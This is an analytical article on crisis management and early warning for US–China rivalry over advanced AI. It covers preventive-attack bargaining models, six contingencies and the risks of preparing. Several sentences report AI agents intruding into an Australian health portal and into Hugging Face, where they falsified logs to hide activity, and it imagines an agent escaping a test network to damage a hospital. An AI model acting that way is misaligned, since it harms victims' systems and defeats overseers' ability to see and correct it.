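# Crisis management and early warning for great-power competition over advanced AI

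## What a decisive AI moment is and why states might prepare for one

In relations between states, crisis management means keeping a dangerous dispute from ending in war. Early warning means spotting such a dispute, or its cause, while leaders still have time to act. Governments and researchers have begun to apply both to the competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mainly between the United States and China. They fear that one country will seem about to gain a lead through AI that its rivals can never make up, or that an AI system in one country will do serious harm in the other. Most of the literature is American. Because no such crisis has happened yet, most of it relies on theory, the Cold War and war games.

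Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls China and the United States the world's two leading AI powers in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In both countries, companies build the systems, and a government must ask its own firms to find out what they have made. Washington has only begun to introduce controls. On 3 December 2026, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed an AI accord with the administration, to set dates for outside audits and internal safeguards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meanwhile, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step, have entered real networks without permission, including an Australian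 government health portal, as the US broadcaster VOA reported. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to such incidents, and they were still developing it in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

### What would make an AI advance decisive

A decisive AI moment is a time when leaders believe that an AI advance has settled, or is about to settle, which state is more powerful.

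The advance most writers have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of important tasks, but their precise definitions differ. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no common definition, but most of its contributors mean a fairly autonomous system that does valuable tasks at human level or better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. A firm could announce AGI under the looser definition while its systems still fell short of the stricter one, and a foreign government would have to work out which definition the firm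 meant.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which can cause confusion. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the new channel, and the White House text has "SI incidents" where the Chinese State Council's has "AI incidents".

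A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. In the usual account, AI could produce one by speeding up AI research. Once AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors, each generation speeds up the development of the next, and a lead of a few months could widen until nobody can close it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

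James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter for the RAND collection, disputes this. To impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival, a state would have to destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a single attack or stop every missile that survived. It could never test its ability to do either under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Rendall and colleagues also describe the opposing worry, that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon's argument is stronger on what a cautious leader could rely on, since a single missed submarine could destroy several cities. But he does not establish what a frightened leader on the other side will believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, holds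 that stability depends on that belief.

There may be no single event to watch for. Members of Congress and security experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that AGI is a contested concept and that the dangers grow as systems gain abilities, rather than depending on one milestone. *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. This gives a rival a reason to act early, even on weak evidence.

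### A real jump, a believed jump and an accident

In a real jump, one country's AI systems gain an ability that changes what its armed forces or spies can do. For example, its AI might be able to quickly break the encryption on a rival's military messages. The country could then read current orders and older messages that its intelligence services had copied and stored but could not decrypt.

In a believed jump, leaders respond to an ability that does not exist or is smaller than they think. Events in December 2026 show how little information outsiders may have. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, called undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other US cyber bodies said in a separate joint statement that recent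 advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that his firm had received a briefing, that the matter was urgent and that he could not give all the details. The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reported that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

The two official statements can both be true if the danger is serious but still some way off. An analyst in Beijing had no way to check this. In a related field, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. Neither discovery shows a decisive lead, but a government that already suspected its rival of being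 close to one could have read the American announcements as confirmation.

The remaining form is an accident that looks like an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American test network, spread and shut down a hospital system in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would find American software and servers, and perhaps falsified logs. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to a text published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where mistrust is deep, one power could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

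These situations need different remedies. Better information can correct a mistaken belief that a state has jumped ahead, and a fast, credible explanation can defuse an accident. If the jump is real, information cannot remove the imbalance of power it creates. But in the first hours, the rival state's leaders may be unable to tell which situation they face.

### How fear of a rival's AI could lead to war

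Scholars of war developed most of the concepts for this problem during and soon after the Cold War. They ask why leaders who would rather avoid war might still go to war.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Suppose a country builds a large computing centre to train AI that finds and repairs holes in its own networks. The same AI can find holes in a neighbour's networks, so the neighbour builds a centre too, and both end up more exposed than before. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article gave the idea its modern form, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the means of defence look just like the means of attack. The second condition applies to AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would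 require looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. For example, a government might wreck a half-built data centre because it fears the model its rival will train there in two years. A preemptive attack is meant to head off an attack that seems imminent. For example, a government might find hostile code in its power grid, conclude that the rival will cut the electricity that night, and hit the rival's servers first. Diplomats may have months to talk a government out of a preventive attack but only hours to stop a preemptive one.

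According to Alnajar's review of Hal Brands's edited volume *Geopolitics of AI*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who has run war games and experiments on escalation, concludes that fear of this kind leads to a first strike far less often than anger or overconfidence does. The finding is only suggestive, because war-game players do not bear a president's responsibility. If it holds, accidents deserve more attention than they now get compared with a decisive lead, because an accident that killed hospital patients, for example, would make people angry.

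Bargaining may fail even when both sides see the situation clearly, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power. Fearon set out this commitment problem in a 1995 article. In an example with invented numbers, two states divide a benefit worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning. The war would settle the division for good and cost each side 50. From next year, AI would give one of them a 90% chance of winning.

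If the declining state fights now, it can expect 450 (half of 1,000, minus 50). If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole 100 this year. After that, the declining state could expect only 40 from a war (a tenth of the remaining 900, minus 50), so the rising state has no reason to leave it more. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140. An even split for all ten years would give each side 500, which is better than war for both, and the rising state would promise it. But nothing will hold the rising state to that promise next year, so the declining state attacks.

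If nuclear weapons raise the harm from war to 1,000, fighting now is worth minus 500, and waiting becomes the better choice even for a state that expects to lose everything later. A preventive attack between nuclear powers therefore makes sense only if leaders consider subjection to the rival worse than the war itself. Whether they would depends on the leaders themselves and cannot be worked out from this arithmetic.

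Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in 1960 with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because the other may be about to. The AI counterpart would be two states that have each hidden cyber weapons in the other's command networks. Each would have a reason to use its weapons before the other finds them, because discovery would make them useless.

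Arms-race stability means that, in ordinary times, neither side has a strong reason to build more or to build faster. Measures that improve crisis stability can weaken it. If both countries scattered copies of their AI systems over many secret sites, a first strike would achieve little, so neither would have much reason to launch one in a crisis. But neither could see what the other had, and each would be tempted to assume the worst and speed up. Keeping the systems in a few large, visible data centres would make them easier to count but also easier to attack.

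In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps sees a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the main danger, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent as well as fast. The encryption discoveries in December came quickly, but those who knew the details withheld them, with good reason, which is some evidence that a fast race will not be transparent.

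### What preparation consists of, and in what order

Early warning gives a government more time to respond. The government chooses indicators, which are observable signs that a feared development is more or less likely, and decides beforehand what it will do when they appear. Good indicators can also show that the development has not happened.

Crisis management supplies the people, procedures and options for the first hours and days of a crisis, so that leaders can do something other than stay silent or use force. Confidence-building measures are limited steps, such as a notification or a visit, that make intentions easier to read. They ease the security dilemma and lower the odds that a rival misreads an accident. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue on AI could serve this purpose, though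 he thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. Verification means checking, by inspection, sensors or other evidence, that a state does what it has declared or promised. It addresses the commitment problem most directly, because a state can rely more on a rival's promise if it can detect a breach early enough to respond.

States have to prepare before a crisis begins. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, recommends having tools ready for specific situations, since improvising everything would take too long. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reaches the same conclusion. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, arguing that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind it but failed to plan for the hardest form those forces might take, and had to rebuild their strategy in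 a hurry. Such failures are easy to find in hindsight, and although they show what leaders had to do without a plan, they don't show that a plan would have worked.

A government first needs to decide which crises it is preparing for and how likely a rival is to attack, because the answers determine what it should watch. It then needs information from its own companies, because it cannot warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system that makes AI firms report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The December milestones for the American accord cover auditors, board committees and internal controls, but CNA's account mentions no duty to report incidents to the government.

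Once reporting is in place, the two sides will have information to send through the incident channel and can agree on rules for using it. Each also needs a crisis team that has practised with the channel before the first real message arrives. Verification will probably come into use last, since it needs an agreement to verify and methods that both sides trust. It also takes the longest to develop, so research on it should begin at the same time as work on the other measures.

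### The objection that preparing may bring the moment closer

A decisive AI moment depends on what leaders believe, and other governments can infer those beliefs from how a state prepares. When a government hardens its data centres, hides its best models and drills its officials for a breakthrough, foreign intelligence services may conclude that it expects one soon, perhaps one of its own. Their governments may then speed up AI development, and the first government will feel vindicated. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and urge Washington not to provoke a race.

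American officials and advisers have already made statements far more provocative than any crisis plan would be. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Brands, in the volume that Alnajar reviews, calls US advantage the bedrock of stability in the age of AGI, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. An incident channel is hard to mistake for a bid for dominance because it works only if both governments take part. Secretly hardening laboratories could much more easily be misread that way, even if the only purpose is to make an attack pointless.

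## Choosing which crises to prepare for

No government can plan for every crisis that AI might cause, so planners work from a short list of contingencies specific enough to rehearse. Six cover most of the dangers that the literature describes: a claimed breakthrough, the discovery of a secret programme, the theft of a leading model, the sabotage of a data centre, an autonomous agent that causes harm abroad, and a military clash involving AI-enabled weapons. For each, planners should work out what would trigger it, what officials would notice first and how they might misread it.

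### Six contingencies

A claimed breakthrough starts when a company or government announces that it has AGI, or a system that can improve itself. At first, foreign officials may have only a press release and some test scores to go on. Participants in the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) considered such scores a poor guide to strategic danger. Officials could therefore mistake a sales claim for a real military capability or, after years of inflated claims, dismiss a true one.

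A government might instead discover that its rival has been training a powerful model at a secret site. The first sign would probably be indirect, such as a large computing centre with no known customer, or a group of prominent researchers who stop publishing. A company guarding its trade secrets would produce much the same signs, but an analyst who already fears that the rival is seeking dominance will be inclined to read them as evidence of it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies lead the work. They add that a state could hide military projects behind this commercial activity, so openness by companies would not rule out a secret project.

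Stealing a leading model means copying its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with enough chips can then run. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that reached that conclusion about new US data centres. The victim might first notice odd traffic leaving its network, or a foreign model that performs suspiciously like its own. Neither proves a break-in. A rival can also train its model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. The American developer Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, its competitors, of doing this on a large scale, though it also credits them with talent. Officials could easily mistake honest progress for theft, or a criminal gang for a foreign intelligence service. Beijing has reason to worry about theft too, since *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center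 for a New American Security in Washington, advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Sabotage of a data centre could involve a bomb, malicious code or a part tampered with before delivery. Iran has already hit Amazon data centres with missiles, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a news story about the CNAS study. A missile leaves little doubt about what happened, but most other methods would first show up as an outage, which could also come from a fire, a faulty update or a power cut. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built with today's supply chains could contain Chinese parts designed for surveillance or sabotage. If investigators found a Chinese component in a burnt-out power unit, it would look like evidence of sabotage even if a loose cable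 had caused the failure.

The outage might also look like the start of a war. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, space systems and missile defences (Fortune, 2026). A commander who lost some of those connections would have to consider whether an attack on the forces themselves would follow.

An autonomous agent might escape from a test network, or overstep its instructions, and damage systems in another country. Lesser incidents have already happened, including the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into the Australian health portal. The victims would first see an intrusion from foreign servers, perhaps with no ransom demand or obvious purpose, and would probably suspect a foreign state. As such accidents become familiar, a state could attack on purpose and blame an agent, which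 would make a truthful explanation harder to believe.

A military clash involving AI-enabled weapons could leave the least time to think. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Sisson takes part in an AI dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019.

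Suppose a Chinese patrol drone near Taiwan mistakes a flare from a US destroyer for a missile launch (the initiation). The drone fires (the action) and sailors die (the effect). The destroyer's captain must then decide whether to shoot down every drone within range, and Washington must decide whether to retaliate (the response). If the response also relies on AI-enabled weapons, they too can fail and start the sequence again. The crisis could also begin with an untraceable fault inside the model, a signal distorted by a solar storm, or a government's deliberate decision to disrupt or destroy something.

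A captain sees what a drone does but not what initiated it, and may well mistake a malfunction for an order from Beijing. In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl points out that observers can hardly tell whether a drone carries AI software, so the captain might not even consider a software error.

### Whether any lead could be decisive

A breakthrough, a secret programme or a stolen model matters most if whoever has the best AI could go on to dominate everyone else. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, whom Fearon quotes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, list five national security problems that AGI could pose:

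1. It could suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons".
2. It could shift the global balance of power.
3. It could let non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.
4. It could lead to artificial entities that threaten global security through their own actions.
5. It could make relations between states less stable.

The case for a decisive lead rests on wonder weapons and a shift in power. A wonder weapon would work quickly, for example by letting one side seize its rival's command networks before the rival could respond. A shift in power could come more slowly, as faster economic growth paid for larger and better forces.

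Rapid self-improvement would make either more likely. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. If AI systems let a laboratory do a year's research in a month, a rival that reached the same point six months later would by then be six years behind at the old pace of research.

Some expect progress to run differently. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought the important abilities would probably arrive piecemeal. Vaynman and Volpe expect leads to be short, and leaders to be too unsure how long a lead will last to gamble on it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage.

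Fearon's objection would hold even if the lead were large. He compares conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape the auction, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that completely disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence.

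A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same time. If there were 200 targets and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. At 99.9%, it would be about 82%, still leaving nearly one chance in five that at least one target survives. Without a realistic test, the attacker could not learn beforehand which success rate to expect, and decoys or random movements would lower its chances further.

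Missile defence would fail for similar reasons, and an attacker could also avoid it altogether. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably and have their targets loaded before launch, leaving no later signal for the defender to hijack. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defender's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about US missile defences. Fearon also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

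New weapons also take time to field. If an AI system designed a superb drone swarm tomorrow, engineers would still have to test it, factories build it and troops learn to use it. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best, which is largely a political task. The delay gives a rival time to adapt, but it is much shorter for cyber weapons. They need no factory, and an attacker already inside a network could use one almost as soon as it was ready.

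Fearon's argument is weakest on command systems. He accepts that a cyberattack might disable them, but expects the loss to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. An attacker with a smaller aim might not need to do either. If China could blind US forces in the western Pacific for three days, it might land troops on Taiwan and leave Washington to decide whether removing them was worth the risk of nuclear war. Fearon acknowledges that such a one-sided ability could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a while.

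The victim might not know that the loss was temporary or that the attacker's aim was limited. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, writes in his reply to Sisson that nuclear and conventional missions often share missiles, bombers and satellite links. An attack meant to blind conventional forces could therefore look like the start of a nuclear strike.

A state can also gain bargaining power without becoming invulnerable. Suppose better submarine tracking cut the number of cities it expected to lose in retaliation from 50 to five. Fearon thinks leaders would still be unlikely to plan a first strike, and that the rival would find ways to protect its forces. But in an auction of risk, a government that expects to lose five cities may bid higher than one that expects to lose 50. It might win concessions over a disputed island, although the outcome would also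 depend on how much each side cared about the island.

Fearon also accepts that if nuclear forces began to look vulnerable, a crisis could set off the reciprocal fear in Schelling's story of the burglar. His remedy is to make those forces harder to destroy, which can take years and so must be done before the crisis. He makes a strong case that AI will not let anyone conquer or disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. But he does not rule out coercion over smaller stakes, and his argument gives little reassurance about Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons.

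Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, puts leaders' beliefs ahead of the facts, because even if Fearon is right, a president who does not believe him may order an attack. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release to think that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Beijing seems less convinced. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in China, but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first and then make better use of the technology. If so, fear of a decisive lead is for now more likely to drive Washington than Beijing to act. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, but companies that need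 investors have good reason to oversell it.

### What planners should assume

In his CNAS study, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, though he does not predict that it will arrive. He does not treat dominance as automatic, because a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power or influence, and might fail if AGI cost more than other ways of doing the same tasks. He considers five ways AGI could alter the balance of power: economic growth, control over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and wider political effects. He also asks planners to consider four phases, in which both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, or both have it. The phases may be hard to separate if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

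Stokes also wants officials to run an exercise on when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. The options that TechRadar quotes from his study range from cyber sabotage to bombing, which he calls the most dangerous. In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism and warned that such ideas might become official policy. Running an exercise would not commit Washington to an attack, and it might well convince officials that bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be reckless. But American planners should assume that Beijing may treat published options as statements of intent.

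In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue for preparing for the hardest events, while acknowledging that nobody knows how AI will develop. They reason that leaders rarely choose their crises. For example, the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce US commitments abroad, and the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East. Even officials who doubt AI's promise should therefore be ready to adapt their plans to events that could come this decade. If those events never come, the plans will have taken some staff time and money.

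Planners can always imagine a worse crisis than the one they are preparing for. Fearon points out that if they may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. A useful worst case therefore needs a plausible mechanism and a response that could help. The worst cases considered should include accidental war as well as a Chinese victory. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats enough stability among competing actors as a precondition for realising AI's benefits.

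Officials who plan for the worst case should not assume it has happened when a crisis begins. A hospital that prepares for a cyberattack will have backups ready whatever causes its computers to fail. But if the government presumes that every failure is an attack, it may retaliate against China for a faulty software update.

### Ranking the contingencies

Sisson describes three ways to rank crises. Planners can multiply each crisis's probability by its harm, count the ways it could begin, or start with the technologies closest to military use. The first method is common, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probabilities. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of a clash at 0.1% and another at 5%, their results differ fiftyfold even if they agree on the harm. Counting leaves out whatever nobody has foreseen. Sun considers the third method the most practical, but warns that immature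 technologies can suddenly come into use, so he would prioritize those near deployment while monitoring the rest.

Broad ratings avoid some of this false precision. Planners should also consider how long leaders would have to decide, because a plan is most valuable when there will be no time to write one. The ratings below are rough judgements for the next few years, and the harm includes any further harm that a mistaken response could cause.

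| Contingency | Likelihood | Possible harm | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent causes harm abroad | High | Deaths if hospitals or power fail; retaliation | Hours |
| Clash involving AI-enabled weapons | Low to moderate | War, possibly nuclear | Minutes to hours |
| Sabotage of a data centre | Moderate | Retaliation and escalation | Hours to days |
| Theft of a leading model | High | Loss of a lead; spread of dangerous abilities | Days to weeks |
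| Claimed breakthrough | High for claims, low for a decisive lead | A faster race; pressure to attack | Days to weeks |
| Secret programme discovered | Low to moderate | Preventive attack | Weeks to months |

Governments should plan first for an AI agent that causes harm abroad, because less serious cases have already happened and officials would have only hours to respond. A military clash is less likely but could do far more damage, and commanders might have only minutes, so governments need to settle most of their rules beforehand. The discovery of a secret AI programme could lead to a disastrous decision, but officials would usually have time to check the evidence unless someone convinced them that they didn't.

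The order of priority also depends on what else is happening. An unexplained outage at a data centre is ordinarily a job mainly for engineers, but during a blockade of Taiwan it would go to the top of the list, and leaders might have to judge its cause within minutes.

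## Estimating when a state would attack a rival's AI programme

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to avoid being overtaken, so analysts cannot estimate the likelihood of such an attack from past cases. They have to combine bargaining theory with evidence of how governments responded to rivals' nuclear programmes and how players behave in war games.

### When attacking beats waiting

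Fearon's commitment problem can be expressed as a comparison of two sums. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different causes of war. In each case, he argued, power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to buy off the declining one.

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year. If the declining state fights now, it expects a share d of the benefit every year from then on, minus a permanent yearly loss c from the damage. If it fights next year or later, it expects only a smaller share, d′. The discount factor D measures how much leaders care about the future. At D = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today, and receiving that benefit every year for ever is worth ten times as much as receiving it once today, because 1/(1 − D) = 10.

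Fighting now is therefore worth (d − c)/(1 − D). If the state waits, the most its rival can hand over today is the whole of this year's benefit, worth 1. After that, the rival has no reason to leave it more than it could win by fighting, which is d′ − c a year, or nothing if the cost exceeds the share. The declining state attacks if

(d − c)/(1 − D) > 1 + D × max(d′ − c, 0)/(1 − D)

The right-hand side already assumes the most generous offer the rival can make today, so when the inequality holds, no immediate concession will prevent the attack.

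If d = 0.5, d′ = 0.1, D = 0.9 and the cost of fighting is 0.2, fighting now is worth (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0 to the declining state. Waiting is worth only 1.0, because the state would be too weak to gain anything by fighting next year. An equal split for ever would be worth 5.0 to each side, so war leaves both worse off than that split would. If the cost rises above 0.4, waiting is worth more than fighting.

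A small chance of catastrophe could account for most of that cost. If a war without nuclear weapons would cost 0.1 a year and a nuclear war 10 a year, a 3% chance of nuclear war would raise the expected cost from 0.1 to about 0.4.

The speed of the shift matters too. If the declining state's expected share fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in steps of 0.05 a year, the state would never be better off attacking at a cost of 0.2. In the first year, fighting would be worth 3.0 and waiting up to 3.25, because the state would still have some bargaining power a year later.

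So far the declining state knows that the shift is coming and that war will stop it. Real leaders would know neither. Let q be their belief that the shift is real and s the chance that an attack stops it. If the shift is real and the attack works, the attacker gets 3.0, as before. If the attack fails, assume that it gets nothing. If the shift was never real, the war still does its damage and the attacker gets 3.0, although waiting would have brought 3.7 (1 today and 0.3 in each later year). Attacking is then worth 3qs + 3(1 − q), and waiting is worth q + 3.7(1 − q), so at a cost of 0.2 an attack pays only if

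s > 0.10 + 0.233/q

Leaders who are certain of the shift need at least a 33% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. Those who think the shift has a 50% chance of happening need a 57% chance of success. If they put the probability of the shift below about 26%, an attack would not be worthwhile even if it were sure to work.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If a failed attack also left the attacker with the yearly loss of 0.2, the required chance of success would rise to 60% for leaders who were certain of the shift and 74% for those who thought it as likely as not. If, without an attack, a false alarm would have been followed by a permanent equal split, an attack could be worthwhile only when leaders thought the shift more likely than not.

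The calculation also counts an attack as successful only if it prevents the shift permanently. If the attack only delays the shift, then at these values the delay must last at least four years to justify it, even for leaders who are certain of everything else. A rich country could rebuild a data centre sooner than that. A covert cyberattack might be worthwhile for a shorter delay because the attacker would lose much less, provided the victim does not trace it and retaliate.

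The model may understate the appeal of attacking because it treats the worst peace as worth zero, whereas leaders might fear that a dominant rival would destroy their state. If they valued life under the rival at minus 0.3 a year, the cost below which they would attack would rise from 0.4 to 0.67.

The model's other omissions affect its estimate in different directions. It leaves out allies, domestic politics and the choice between a blockade, a cyberattack and a bomb. It also assumes that both sides know the costs and the balance of power, whereas real states hide their strengths and bluff, which is the other main cause of war in Fearon's 1995 article. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks were already compromised. Two governments could therefore both expect to win. The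 model also omits dangers the rivals share. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race itself to include misuse and loss of control, and finds that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

An analyst can use the model to work out what a government would need to believe before an attack made sense, and which of those beliefs matter most. The model cannot give the probability of war, because its numbers are invented.

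### What leaders would weigh

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for international stability, leaving aside how technically likely that progress is. Its framework has four variables, according to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025). All four have a counterpart in the model.

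The first factor is how quickly power is expected to shift and whether the shift would last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, as in the example where power shifts by 0.05 a year. If AI systems improve themselves and quickly change the military balance, the pressure to attack grows. Leaders would also consider whether the first country to adopt AGI would keep its advantage, since they would have little reason to go to war over a lead that would disappear by itself.

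Another question is whether an attack would work. A bomb can wreck a data centre, but the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere may survive. Rendall and colleagues think that eliminating a rival's programme may not be feasible and doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. A programme that relied on one enormous training site would be easier to set back than one that could move its work elsewhere.

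The risks of attacking include retaliation, escalation and adverse reactions from other countries. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless. Training a model looks much like ordinary business, so an attack on it would be hard to justify to the attacker's allies and public.

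The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because they expect a war or because they expect unbearable demands once the rival is stronger. The model assumes that the rising state will take everything it can. If leaders expected it to leave them even 0.23 a year, waiting would be worth slightly more than the 3.0 they could get by fighting. Diplomacy can change this variable most easily, because a government can change what its rival expects of it without giving up any computing power.

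Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Their revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison but refers to preventive attacks instead of war. The change is useful because some attacks, especially covert ones, would not lead to war.

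The model gives one reason why a monopolist might be more dangerous. Suppose a state with AGI can expect a share of 0.9 from fighting today but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. Its share falls by 0.4, as in the earlier example, but it would attack even if it expected the war to bring losses of up to 0.8, twice the previous limit, because it is much more likely to win a war today. It would also know that AGI worked, and might use it to plan the attack. But it would have less to fear from waiting, since its rival would be its equal rather than its master, and a satisfied leader may see no need to gamble. By this reasoning, Washington is the likelier attacker if the United States reaches AGI first. In his CNAS study, Stokes discusses the opposite case, in which a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI first or close to it, and says that Washington should then consider strikes on Chinese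 data centres.

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs, which helps explain why the overall estimate is low.

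Clark argues that advisers who teach officials how powerful AI might be could help them prepare, but would also give them more reason to attack. Keeping officials ignorant is a poor solution, because they might learn the same thing later from an alarming intelligence report and have far less time to think. Advisers can at least explain the obstacles to a successful attack as well as the technology's potential power.

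Others rate the danger higher. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that commitment problems especially create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors think attacks are much more likely still. They proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Some of this disagreement may be about words, since a 2% chance of war between nuclear powers is both low and significant. The rest is largely about whether leaders will come to believe that AI could give one state a decisive lead.

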